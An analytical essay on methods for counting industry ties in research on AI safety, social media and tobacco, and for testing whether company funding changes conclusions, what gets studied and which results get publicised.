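A hand-picked set of papers can give quite a different result. For *What holds AI safety together?*, social science PhD students used reading lists, forums and Google Scholar to choose 200 papers representing what practitioners see as the field's canon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced more of those papers than any other institution. In the conference count, the same three companies appear on at most 232 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 10%. One reader of the canon study asked whether it included the roughly 185 papers from MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with mentors from other institutions. It makes sense to run the same count on both kinds of set, because the canon probably shapes opinion more, while a broad set depends less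 on the investigator's taste.

### Finding the ties

A disclosure form filled in for *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) is a good starting point for deciding which ties to record. It covers funding, free computing power or models, past and present jobs, shares and relatives at any company with a financial interest in language models, whether or not the authors think these affected the work. One author reported a job at a bank, and the form even records that a Swiss public grant paid about $70 for access to models.

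| Tie | Where to look | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, now or earlier | Affiliations on old papers, CVs | An index lists an employer the author never had |
| Funding | Acknowledgements, companies' lists of award winners, CVs | Nobody reports the money, or the index drops it |
| Collaboration | Co-authors' affiliations | One paper with a very large team gives everyone on it a tie |
| Free models or computing power | Acknowledgements, methods sections | Authors don't think of it as support |
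| Shares, consulting, family | Declarations of interest | Outsiders can rarely see it |

Bibliographic indexes speed up this work, but they have large gaps. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, collected evidence of faults in the index of that name. One study they cite found that more than 60% of its records lack some or all information about authors' institutions. In another study's search for papers from École des Ponts, a French engineering school, OpenAlex found 93% of the school's known output, but 24% of the papers it returned belonged to other institutions. Its software can also mistake a funder named in a paper for an author's employer. Borrego's own profile listed eight institutions where he had never worked, and Urbano's listed eleven. When an investigator is looking for industry ties, a false employer is a more serious error than a missing one because it can lead to a wrongful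 accusation.

Scopus, a commercial index, has gaps too. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) examined 14 papers that acknowledged funding, and Scopus lacked the funding text for five of them and the funders' names for six. The sample is too small to give a reliable error rate, but it shows that an empty funding field doesn't mean a paper had no funder. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found 37 papers in Scopus with no affiliations, and an author from Antwerp whom OpenAlex had listed at a nuclear institute in Minsk. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) avoided such problems by taking affiliations directly from the PDFs of conference papers.

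An index can also improve during a study. By January 2026, OpenAlex (2026) had extracted 27 million links between papers and funders from the full text of PDFs. Anyone who repeats an old count with the new data may find more company funding even if companies have paid for nothing new, so a comparison over time should use one version of the index for every year.

Companies' announcements can fill some gaps. In 2025 Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog named more than a thousand people who had received awards or fellowships, while OpenAlex listed only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta or Facebook. They took this as a sign of poor disclosure, which is plausible, but other papers may have acknowledged Meta in text that OpenAlex had not yet processed.

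### Sorting funders' names

Funders appear under many names, and someone has to decide which of them are companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) starts with 78,333 funder names from Scopus. Of these, 4,206 occurred at least ten times and accounted for 74% of all funding mentions. One person looked up each of the 4,206 and classed a funder as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit. This produced 382 company names, which the team reduced to 216 by merging variants such as "Amazon", "AWS" and "Amazon Research". Software then compared the other 74,127 names with those 216 and accepted any match of at least 90%. This added 2,754 names to the original 382, for a total of 3,136.

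This procedure is sensible for such a long list, but it misses any company that funded only a few papers and has a name unlike those of the bigger ones. Nobody checked the first reader's judgements either. The rule also groups a charitable foundation with public funders, even if most of its wealth is in AI shares. For AI safety, a separate category for such foundations would be better.

### Time windows and checks by hand

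Ties need a cutoff, or a summer job in 2005 would count against a paper from 2026. One reasonable cutoff is the period covered by the journal's own rules on competing interests, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. A Meta grant that ended three and a half years before publication would then count for a paper in *PNAS* or *Science*, but not for one in *Nature*. For comparing journals, it is fairer to use the same period for all of them.

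Software flags some papers that have no industry tie and misses some that do, so the investigator needs to check some flagged papers and some unflagged ones. Suppose it flags 600 of 2,000 papers, or 30%. The investigator checks 100 flagged papers and finds that 90 have a tie, then checks 100 unflagged papers and finds that 15 do. The best estimate is then 540 papers with ties among the flagged (90% of 600) and 210 among the unflagged (15% of 1,400), for a total of 750, or 37.5% of the set. Because each check covered only 100 papers, the true share could easily be anywhere from 32% to 43%. Checking only the flagged papers would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction, from 30% to 27%.

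### Social media research

In the most thorough count of this kind, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) searched *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals for papers that mention social media or a major platform. They used shared references to identify a core of 295 papers by 1,210 authors. For each author, they recorded every year in which the author received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked there, or collaborated with the company's staff. They confirmed each funding and employment tie with a source other than OpenAlex. A paper counted as tied if at least one author had a tie within the journal's time window.

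| Evidence of a tie | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee is among the authors | 8% |
| The authors declare a competing interest | 13% |
| A tie is visible somewhere in the paper | 20% |
| A tie appears in the paper or in public records | 49% (95% interval 43% to 55%) |

In 227 of the papers, the authors declared no competing interests, but 42% of those papers had an industry tie. The team found no clear sign that disclosure had improved over the years.

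The 49% is the share of papers with at least one author who had an industry tie, so it does not mean that companies paid for half of the research. Collaboration was the most common kind of tie, ahead of funding, and employment was rare. A tie to Google counted even if the paper was about Facebook. Larger teams also raise the figure, even if companies support no more people. In this group, 21% of the authors had a tie, so a paper with four of them picked at random would have a 61% chance of including at least one with a tie.

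The mix of funding, collaboration and employment ties was similar in papers that disclosed a tie and papers that didn't. This counts against one possible explanation for some of the missing disclosures, that many researchers don't consider a joint paper with a Google employee a competing interest. If authors had left out only the ties they thought trivial, the mix should have differed between the two groups.

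The gap between 20% and 49% means that readers who rely on the papers alone will miss more than half of the ties, and further searching could only widen it. A count of ties can't by itself show that any author would have reached a different conclusion without one.

The ties were concentrated in a small group. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up "company-years", so two years of support from both Meta and Google would count as four. The average author had 1.27 company-years, and the highest total was 33. The top 10% of authors had 79% of all company-years. Some concentration was inevitable because only 21% of authors had any ties, but if those authors had shared the company-years equally, the top 10% would have had only about half.

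Authors with three or more papers in the set were likely to have an industry tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Companies may seek out scientists who are already prominent, or access to company data may help scientists become prominent. The count can't distinguish between these explanations, but both would leave few leading researchers without ties.

Papers with industry ties received about twice as much attention as papers without them, including citations, news stories and mentions in policy documents. This may be partly because company data allow larger and more striking studies.

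The team also sorted the papers into five topics by their shared references. In three of them (mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour), the share of tied papers was close to the average. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. This could be because companies prefer to fund research on users' behaviour rather than on their own products, or because they have more data to offer people who study sharing. With only 31 to 82 papers in each topic, the choices of a few productive groups could also have a large effect on the results.

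The team declared its own ties, including one author's place on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 and Microsoft's support for a research centre where two of the authors work. It has not released its data because it could not adequately anonymize it, so no one else can check the coding.

### Editors and reviewers

Editors choose which papers to send out for review and which to accept, so their ties matter too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and 34% of these editors had a tie, compared with 21% of authors. Some of that difference probably comes from the search, since the team also read editors' CVs but not authors'. Editors with a tie in the journal's time window handled 35% of the 167 papers, and none of those papers mentioned the ties.

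Editors with industry ties handled about 58 papers, and six or so of those (11%) had an author who had recently written with the editor. The team found no such case among editors without ties. With so few cases, the difference is less damning than it sounds.

Reviewers are harder to study because most are anonymous. The team found 82 who had agreed to be named, on 49 papers, and 29.9% of them had a recent industry tie. Reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't, and the sample is so small that the true rate could be between 20% and 40%.

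### The 14% detection rate

The team also used editors' CVs to test its method, comparing the funding listed in them with what it could find in published acknowledgements and companies' award lists. The acknowledgements and award lists revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Most of the missing years involved Meta or Google.

The 49% can't be corrected by dividing it by 0.14, because the 49% describes papers and the 14% describes years of funding. The division would also give 350%, which is impossible. If Meta had funded one editor for seven years and public data revealed one of those years, the search would find 14% of the years but 100% of the people with ties. If Meta had instead funded seven editors for one year each and public data revealed one of them, the search would still find 14% of the years but would miss six of the seven people.

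The same rate can therefore mean that the search missed hardly anyone or nearly everyone. In this field, ties are concentrated in a small group, so many of the missing years probably belong to people the search had already flagged. The 14% also covers only funding. Collaboration is much easier to find, because the evidence is a published paper with a company employee's name on it. Editors are also unusually senior, so their rate might not apply to a typical author. The low figure is a good reason to treat 49% as a minimum, but it doesn't show how much higher the true figure is. To find out, someone would have to read the CVs of a random sample of authors and count how many papers classified as untied turn out to have ties.

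### Reworking the 80% estimate

Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated "industrial saturation", the share of papers with an industry tie among their authors, editors or reviewers. Of 295 papers, 194 had an author or editor with a known tie, which left 101. If each of those had two reviewers and each reviewer had a 29.9% chance of a tie, the chance that neither had one is 0.701 × 0.701, or 49.1%. About 51 of the 101 papers (50.9%) would then have at least one reviewer with a tie, bringing the total to 245 of 295, or 83%.

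The paper reports 79.9%, with an interval from 74% to 85%. The difference may come from the figure of 194, which is 66% of all 295 papers. The 66% seems to describe only the 167 papers with academic editors, which would contribute about 110 tied papers. If 49% of the other 128 had a tied author, they would add another 63, for a total of 173. Repeating the reviewer step with 173 gives 79.7%, almost exactly the published result.

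The error, if it is one, makes little difference. The assumption that reviewers' ties are independent matters more, because an editor might choose both reviewers from the same circle. In the extreme case, where both reviewers have a tie or neither does, the estimate falls to 71%.

A bigger problem is the conclusion that no more than one paper in five is likely to be "independent of industry influence". The calculation counts a paper by independent authors as tied to industry if one of its anonymous reviewers recently had a Google grant, even though that reviewer may have had no effect on the paper or may have made it more critical of Google.

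### Company funding at AI conferences

The largest count for AI itself is by Gnewuch and colleagues, who checked 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences between 2018 and 2022 against their list of 3,136 company names. Companies had funded 4,801 of the papers (9.6%), other funders had funded 25,190 (50.6%), and 19,820 (39.8%) acknowledged no funding. The industry share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

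These shares depend on acknowledgements, so they measure something different from the 49% for social media. Past grants, jobs and collaborations don't count. A paper written entirely by Google employees would count as unfunded if it thanked no funder. The Scopus data also lacked NeurIPS, one of the most important conferences in the field, so the team had to substitute another conference.

Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. This may be because companies choose better projects, fund researchers who are already well known, or supply tools that other researchers later cite.

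Different citation thresholds produced the paper's more striking result, that 12% of industry-funded papers achieved high impact against 4% and 2% of the others. The percentages are each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number h such that h papers from a five-year period have at least h citations each. It was 570 for industry-funded papers and 893 for those with other funding, so papers with other funding needed more citations to count as high impact. The paper also reports that the type of funding explains 13.3% of the variation in citations. That figure comes from a correlation of 0.133, which has to be squared, so the correct figure is about 1.8%.

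The claim that industry-funded research is insular is also weak. The share of references in industry-funded papers that went to other industry-funded papers was 2 percentage points above the average share across all three groups. Papers with other funding and unfunded papers favoured their own group by more. Industry-funded papers cited newer work, but their references were on average only a few months younger.

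The data end in 2022, so they are nearly useless for AI safety. According to the LessWrong count, 95% of the safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences since 2019 appeared after 2022.

### Counts of AI safety papers

Nobody appears to have repeated the social media search for AI safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* comes closest. It searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names from a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders, then used a language model to verify each match. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed link. Google DeepMind appeared on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was thanked in 120 papers, more than ten times as many as any other philanthropic funder.

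The share of safety papers with a link to any listed organisation or funder fell from 5 out of 9 in 2019 to 150 out of 954 in 2026. So most of the growth has come from people outside the established safety organisations, which is some evidence against the idea that a few companies and donors control the field. But the search covered only what was printed in the papers. It would miss a professor whose Google grant ended last year, and any company not on the list. The people who ran the search estimate that it missed about 10% of the affiliations they were looking for.

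Small coding choices also changed which organisation ranked first. The makers credited each paper to one main organisation, and a company qualified only if its staff led the work. Under that rule, Google DeepMind had 42 papers instead of 107 and fell behind MATS and the Canadian institute Mila. The rule was looser for organisations that aren't companies, so Mila could get credit for a paper its members had only co-written or mentored. Fellowships can also hide industry ties, because a MATS fellow with a mentor at Anthropic may list only a university on the paper.

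A proper count would be affordable, because a random sample of 200 of the 2,328 papers would be enough to estimate the share with ties to within about 7 percentage points. The main task would be looking up every author's past jobs, grants and co-authors. The investigator should publish at least three figures: papers with a company employee among the authors, papers whose authors recently had company money or jobs, and papers with any tie, including collaboration.

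The last figure could be very high. In the network of 200 canonical papers, fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of the best-connected quarter. *What holds AI safety together?* notes that such people often moved between universities and industry in mid-career. Under the loosest definition, most leading safety researchers might count as tied to industry, leaving few independent researchers whose conclusions an investigator could compare with theirs.

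## Testing whether funding changes conclusions

Testing for outcome bias requires recording what each paper concludes as well as its industry ties. Medical researchers have run such tests since the mid-1990s. They gather studies of the same question, such as whether a drug works, and have people code each conclusion as favourable to the industry or not. They then compare the share of favourable conclusions among studies with and without industry ties, and check whether differences in quality or topic could explain any gap.

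The studies compared should all address the same question, because success rates vary for reasons unrelated to money. If companies mostly funded studies of headache pills and governments mostly funded studies of pancreatic cancer, the company studies would report more successes even if everyone were honest. The coders also shouldn't know who paid for a study. A coder who distrusts tobacco companies may read an ambiguous sentence by one of their consultants as a denial of harm.

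### Reviews of passive smoking

The starkest result comes from Barnes and Bero's 1998 study of 106 review articles on the health effects of second-hand smoke. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero recalls that they expected the reviews that found no harm to be of poor quality, published in conference proceedings without peer review, and written by authors with tobacco ties, but only the tobacco ties were associated with finding no harm. *Seven mistakes and potential solutions in epidemiology* (Bhopal, 2009) gives the counts needed to rebuild the table.

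| Authors | Found no harm | Found harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Without known ties | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| All reviews | 39 | 67 | 106 |

Of the 31 tied reviews, 29 (93.5%) found no harm, compared with 10 of the 75 others (13.3%). The risk ratio is 7.0. Bhopal mistakenly prints 96.1% instead of 93.5%, and a ratio of 7.3.

The odds ratio is calculated from the same four numbers. Odds are the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it didn't. For the tied reviews, the odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2, or 14.5. For the others, they were 10 to 65, or 0.154. The odds ratio is 14.5 divided by 0.154, or about 94.

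Barnes and Bero then used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, to adjust for quality, peer review, year of publication and the disease each review covered. After this adjustment, the odds ratio for industry ties fell only slightly, to 88.4, with a 95% interval from 16.4 to 476.5. No other factor had a clear effect, but the interval for quality ran from below 0.1 to 67.5, so the study could not rule out an effect of quality.

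### Why "88 times more likely" is wrong

The adjusted odds ratio of 88.4 means that tied reviews were about seven times as likely as other reviews to find no harm, not 88 times as likely. Among the other reviews, 13.3% found no harm, which is odds of 0.154. Multiplying those odds by 88.4 gives 13.6 reviews that found no harm for every one that found harm, a rate of 93%. Even a rate of 100% would have been only 7.5 times as high as 13.3%.

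This mistake is common. Bhopal notes that the *BMJ*, a medical journal, misread the figure as a risk ratio. Bero's own chapter describes reviews that found no harm as "about 90 times more likely" to have tobacco funding. This reverses the comparison, but the number is still wrong. Of the 39 reviews that found no harm, 74% had industry ties, against 3% of the 67 that found harm, so the no-harm reviews were about 25 times more likely to have ties.

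The BMJ's *Rare Distinction and Common Fallacy*, a reader's reply to an article that advised against using odds ratios for common events, calls the odds ratio the "gold standard". It argues that a risk ratio depends on which outcome one counts. In the passive smoking data, tied reviews were 7.0 times as likely as untied reviews to find no harm, but untied reviews were 13.4 times as likely as tied reviews to find harm. The odds ratio combines the two (7.0 × 13.4 = 94) and has the same size whichever outcome one counts.

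This is an advantage for statisticians, but hardly anyone else thinks in odds. The odds ratio is also unstable when one cell of the table is nearly empty. If one more tied review had found harm, the crude odds ratio would have fallen from 94 to 61, and with one fewer, it would have risen to 195. The risk ratio would have stayed between 6.8 and 7.3. It is best to print the four counts so that readers can calculate whichever ratio they prefer.

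### Drug and device studies

Passive smoking is an extreme case. The Cochrane review of drug and device studies gives a better idea of the usual gap. Each paper it pooled compared a set of sponsored studies with a set of other studies.

| Outcome in sponsored studies | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers | Rated quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
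| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | Not stated |

If half of independent studies reached favourable conclusions, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that 67% of sponsored studies did. The review has only four papers on harms, too few to support its description of the results as "similar". The data are compatible with sponsored studies being a third less likely than independent ones to report favourable results on harms, or nearly three times as likely.

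The 0.83 ratio for agreement between results and conclusions may be the most useful figure for AI. It means that conclusions in sponsored studies were more often unsupported by the studies' own data. If conclusions matched results in 90% of independent studies, they would match in about 75% of sponsored ones. An outsider can check this without leaked documents by coding a paper's results and conclusions separately.

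Some newer figures are weaker evidence that funding changes conclusions than they seem. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 trials, 409 of which had industry funding. Of those 409, 364 (89%) favoured the sponsor's product. But the study gives no matching figure for trials without industry funding, and a high rate was likely anyway because doctors probably cite successful treatments more than failed ones.

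Comparing degrees of funding is more informative. Conclusions favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Siena and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 2.9, but the risk ratio is only 1.15. Study design made a similar difference. Conclusions favoured the sponsor in 98% of trials without random assignment and 86% of randomised trials, so a comparison of funders that ignored design could easily mislead.

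### What quality checks miss

Reviewers normally check how a trial assigned patients to treatments, whether it concealed those assignments, how well it followed patients up, and whether it reported outcomes selectively. In the Cochrane review, sponsored studies did no worse on these checks than other studies. The checks show whether a trial answered its question properly, but a company can also gain by choosing the question.

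*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) lists several ways a company can tilt a drug trial in its favor. It can pick a weak competitor or a convenient dose for comparison, recruit patients who are likely to respond, or end the trial at a helpful moment. Merck used most of these techniques in one or another of its trials of the painkiller rofecoxib. Companies can also leave whole trials unpublished. Antidepressant trials with positive results were much more likely to appear in journals than those with negative results, so each published trial could pass a quality check while the literature as a whole exaggerated how well the drugs worked.

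In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study that linked second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Tobacco companies argued that some of his "non-smokers" had really smoked, and secretly organised a study in Japan to support this. A law firm managed the project, and an industry consultant published the results as sole author. Bero recounts that E. Yano, one of the Japanese investigators, kept the original data and later showed that the published analysis left out data that didn't support the companies' argument. Including all the data changed the conclusion, but no checklist applied to the published article could have caught the omission.

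Reanalysis is the obvious remedy, but it requires data that are rarely available. Among 600 highly cited trials, Siena and colleagues found that data were already available to others for one of the 303 funded by industry alone and 15 of the other 297.

### Objections to calling the gap bias

A company may drop weak drugs early and pay for large trials only when a drug looks promising. Its trials would then succeed more often even if it ran them perfectly. Sismondo is therefore too quick to argue that, because non-industry funding has no reason to skew results in a consistent direction, "one can only conclude" that industry funding biases trials. However, promising drugs can't explain why trials' conclusions are more favorable than their results, or why negative antidepressant trials were missing from the published literature.

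The gap also can't show whether money changed anyone's mind. Tobacco companies could hire reviewers who already doubted that second-hand smoke was harmful, which is industrial selection rather than persuasion. Both processes distort the literature, but they call for different remedies. Disclosure rules might make a wavering author more careful, but they would do little about a sincere sceptic whom a company had made more prominent.

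A gap by itself also doesn't show which group is wrong. The tobacco industry claimed that the independent reviews were biased because journals prefer studies that find an effect. Bero replies that about 20% of the published peer-reviewed articles on passive smoking reported no statistically significant effect, and that such studies merely took about two years longer to appear. This reply doesn't account for studies that were never published. The stronger answer is that other evidence settled the matter. By 1986, two major US scientific reports had concluded that second-hand smoke causes disease. Many questions about AI risk don't yet have evidence that settles them.

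Another difficulty is that "funding" can mean different things. Sismondo estimates that 70–75% of the drug industry's spending on clinical trials goes to contract research companies instead of independent researchers. The sponsor usually designs the trial, analyses the data and arranges for someone to write the paper. Cochrane's ratios therefore mostly reflect the effect of company control. A closer parallel in AI is a company evaluating its own model. The effect might be much smaller, or absent, for a university researcher with a small company grant.

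### Designing the test for AI safety

A drug company wants its drug to work, so researchers can easily code a study's conclusion as favourable or unfavourable to the company. It is harder to tell which conclusions favour an AI developer. A paper that rates the risk of catastrophe as low would help a company that wants to avoid regulation, but not one that benefits from warnings, as some critics think frontier developers do. An investigator who codes "low risk" as favourable to these developers is assuming that the critics are wrong.

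Whether a paper prefers self-regulation to binding law is a better measure, especially when the papers discuss a bill on which the funder has taken a public position. Whether a paper rates the funder's model as safer than a rival's is better still, because the investigator can then compare researchers tied to different companies. Suppose that papers by authors tied to company A rate A's model as safer than B's in 70% of cases, and papers by authors tied to company B do so in 50%. If both groups tested the same versions, the 20-point gap can't come from A's model being safer, since that would have raised both figures. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, which examined reviews of artificially sweetened drinks, likewise put reviews funded by competing industries in a separate group.

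Differences in model access can bias this comparison. Researchers tied to A may have tested an unreleased version or seen safeguards that outsiders couldn't examine, and might rate the model as safer because they knew more. Including only papers that used publicly available models makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out the research where a company has the most control over what researchers can see.

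Authors' beliefs are harder to control for. People who think that companies can manage AI safely may be more willing to work for one. It can help to look at what the same people wrote before they had any industry ties. In an invented example, 65% of papers by company-funded authors favor self-regulation, against 50% of papers by other authors. If 60% of the funded authors' earlier papers also favored it, and the other authors' rate hadn't changed, then 10 points of the 15-point gap existed before the funding. Funding could explain at most the other 5 points, and even those might reflect what the authors learned from working with the company.

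Bhopal recommends that investigators compare the two groups in detail before they look at any outcome. He cites a survey of moderate drinkers and non-drinkers in which 27 of 30 factors associated with heart disease were more common among the non-drinkers. He doubts that any statistical adjustment can isolate the effect of alcohol when the groups differ that much. An AI safety study should likewise start with a table of the authors' seniority, discipline, country, earlier opinions and access to models. If the groups barely overlap, the investigator should say that the comparison can't isolate the effect of funding.

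The coding will need a trial run too. The coders who labelled news articles for Birhane and colleagues often disagreed, and conclusions about AI policy may be just as hard to classify. Someone other than the coders should first remove names, affiliations and acknowledgements from the papers. The coders should then read the papers and guess who funded each one. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

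### How many papers it takes

Suppose that 50% of papers without industry ties prefer self-regulation, and the investigator wants to be able to detect a rate of 65% among tied papers. That is a risk ratio of 1.3, close to what Cochrane found in medicine. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With those settings, the number of papers needed in each group is roughly:

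7.85 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.15² = 167

The 7.85 comes from the two chosen probabilities, the terms in brackets measure the random variation in each group, and 0.15 is the difference to detect. A slightly more exact formula gives 170 papers per group, so the study needs about 340 papers on one question. With only 50 per group, it would miss a real difference of this size about two times in three. A gap as large as the one in passive smoking research would be obvious with 15 papers per group, so a small study can rule out influence that large but not influence much smaller than that.

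Papers from one laboratory tend to agree with each other, so four of them provide less information than four papers from different laboratories. If each laboratory contributes four papers and the correlation between their conclusions is 0.2, the investigator needs 1.6 times as many papers as if the conclusions were independent, or about 270 per group.

Mistakes in classifying ties also make the measured difference smaller. If 10% of the papers in the "tied" group have no real tie and 15% of the "untied" group have an undiscovered tie, the expected rates become 63.5% and 52.3%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to about 11, and detecting it takes about 300 papers per group even if every paper comes from a different laboratory.

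The study of sweetened drinks included too few papers to estimate the effect of funding precisely. Three of four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with 1 of 23 others, a risk ratio of 17 with a confidence interval from 2 to 127. Some of the 23 hadn't disclosed their funding, and when the researchers excluded those, the comparison was with 1 of 10 and the ratio fell to 7.5. The direction of the result is believable, but its size depended heavily on how the researchers treated reviews that didn't disclose their funding. Missing funding disclosures are also common in AI papers.

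### Comparing company and outside evaluations

The existing counts of industry ties in AI and social media research can't show whether funding changes conclusions, because they cover who had ties and how much attention papers received, but not what the papers concluded. Meta used a looser statistical threshold for benefits than for harms, which suggests that funding may affect conclusions, but this evidence comes from a single pair of studies.

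Comparing different groups' evaluations of the same model is closer to a real test of whether funding changes conclusions, since scores are easier to compare than arguments. But the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3 on FrontierMath doesn't isolate the effect of funding either, because the two groups tested different versions of the model and OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

A fairer comparison would have three groups run the same tests on the same model version with the same computing power: the developer, an outside group that depends on the developer for money or special access, and an outside group with neither. Using the same models reduces the number of comparisons needed. Suppose the developer reported a lower rate of harmful behaviour than the independent group in 28 of 40 tests. If neither group tended to report lower rates, a split at least that uneven would occur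 less than 2% of the time.

Company staff may be better than outsiders at getting a model to perform, so the investigator should include some tests on which a high score is good for the company and others on which it is bad. Skill should raise a model's score both in mathematics and in a test of whether it can help someone build a weapon. If company staff get higher scores from the model than outsiders do in mathematics but lower scores on the weapons test, skill is a poor explanation. The staff may have tried less hard on the weapons test, but the company's safeguards could also have blocked more of the answers. All the groups would therefore need to test the model with the same safeguard settings.

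Random assignment would separate the effect of funding from the effects of beliefs and ability much more reliably. A funder with 60 suitable applicants for 30 grants could draw lots, and researchers could later compare what the winners and losers concluded. But with one paper from each applicant, the study would have only about a one in five chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of papers reaching a given conclusion, so several funders would have to run the same lottery and pool their results.

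## Testing whether funding changes what is studied and repeated

A company can change what a field appears to believe without changing any researcher's conclusions. Suppose 100 laboratories study whether a product is harmful, and each publishes one paper a year. Fifty use a test that finds harm 80% of the time, and the other fifty use one that finds it 20% of the time, so 50 of the 100 papers (40 + 10) report harm. The company then funds the second group, which triples its output to 150 papers, 30 of which report harm. Now 70 of 200 papers report harm, or 35%.

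After the grant, the funded laboratories produced a larger share of the literature, but their results didn't change. They found harm in 20% of their papers both before and after, so an investigator who compared only those results would miss the shift. To detect it, the investigator has to record which test each paper used. The share of papers using the less sensitive test rose from 50% to 75%.

Neither the arithmetic nor the funding records show which test measures harm properly, so someone still has to find that out. If the 80% test produces a lot of false alarms, the company has made the literature more accurate.

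### Industrial selection

Holman and Bruner trace industrial selection through research on heart drugs that made patients more likely to die. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard treated only high-risk patients and counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference the companies organised on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs.

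Winkle later noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth held the same views before and after he started working with companies, so comparing the two periods would have shown no sign of bias. By 1986 researchers without company money were also using his measure, so comparing funded papers with unfunded ones, the usual test for outcome bias, might have found little difference. Several company-funded researchers later helped lead the trial that exposed the danger, which suggests that they had been sincere.

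Holman and Bruner also simulated the process, to check that it works even if money doesn't affect anyone's judgement. In each simulation, 20 researchers try to work out whether a drug is better than no treatment. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, but each researcher's method makes the drug look somewhat better or worse than it is. A company funds anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set amount, such as 3 percentage points, and the money lets them run more trials. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and their replacement copies the method of an existing researcher, most often a productive one.

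Even small amounts of funding made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the right answer. If all the researchers used the same method, the company had nobody to select and the effect disappeared. Public money could make things worse, because an agency that funded the most productive researchers favoured those whose productivity the company had already raised. This affects the choice of a comparison group, since a researcher with only public grants today may have won them because of earlier company money.

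The effect can also outlast the funding. In the 100-laboratory example, suppose ten laboratories in each group close, and 20 new ones choose each test in proportion to its share of the papers they read. Since 75% of the papers use the less sensitive test, 15 adopt it and five adopt the other. If the company then stops paying and every laboratory goes back to one paper a year, 47% of papers find harm instead of the original 50%.

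A simulation like this shows that industrial selection can happen, but not how often it does. The simulated company also knows exactly how much each researcher's method favors the drug. A real funder has to guess from past papers, though this may not be very hard for a well-established method.

### Selective sharing

A company can also publicise the results it likes without interfering in the research. In 1954 the tobacco companies' research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies. Weatherall and colleagues modelled this strategy with scientists who compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Policymakers see the results of some of the scientists, and a propagandist also sends them every result that happens to favour the old treatment. All the results are genuine,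 but under many conditions the scientists become almost certain that the new treatment is better while the policymakers become almost certain that it is worse.

The propagandist depends on small studies. Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time. In about 26% of studies with ten patients, it will succeed fewer than five times, so the results will favour the old treatment. Fewer than one in a thousand studies with 1,000 patients will favour the old treatment. If a field divides 1,000 patients among 100 small studies, the propagandist gets about 26 misleading results to publicise, whereas a single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly provide none.

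In simulations, policymakers did better when they heard from more scientists. Journalists could mislead them without meaning to. When a journalist reported one result from each side every time, the policymakers still learned the truth, but more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random.

Selective sharing is easier to detect than selective funding because people can see which studies a company shares. An investigator can list every study on a question and check which ones the company cites in its submissions to lawmakers. Suppose 60 of 100 studies find that a safeguard fails, and the company cites 20 of the 100. If it chose them at random, about 12 of the 20 would be expected to report failure. If only five do, chance is unlikely to explain it, since a random selection would include five or fewer less than once in a thousand tries. The company might have a good reason,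 such as citing only studies of its current model, so it helps to do the same count for a group with no stake in the answer.

### What companies and universities study

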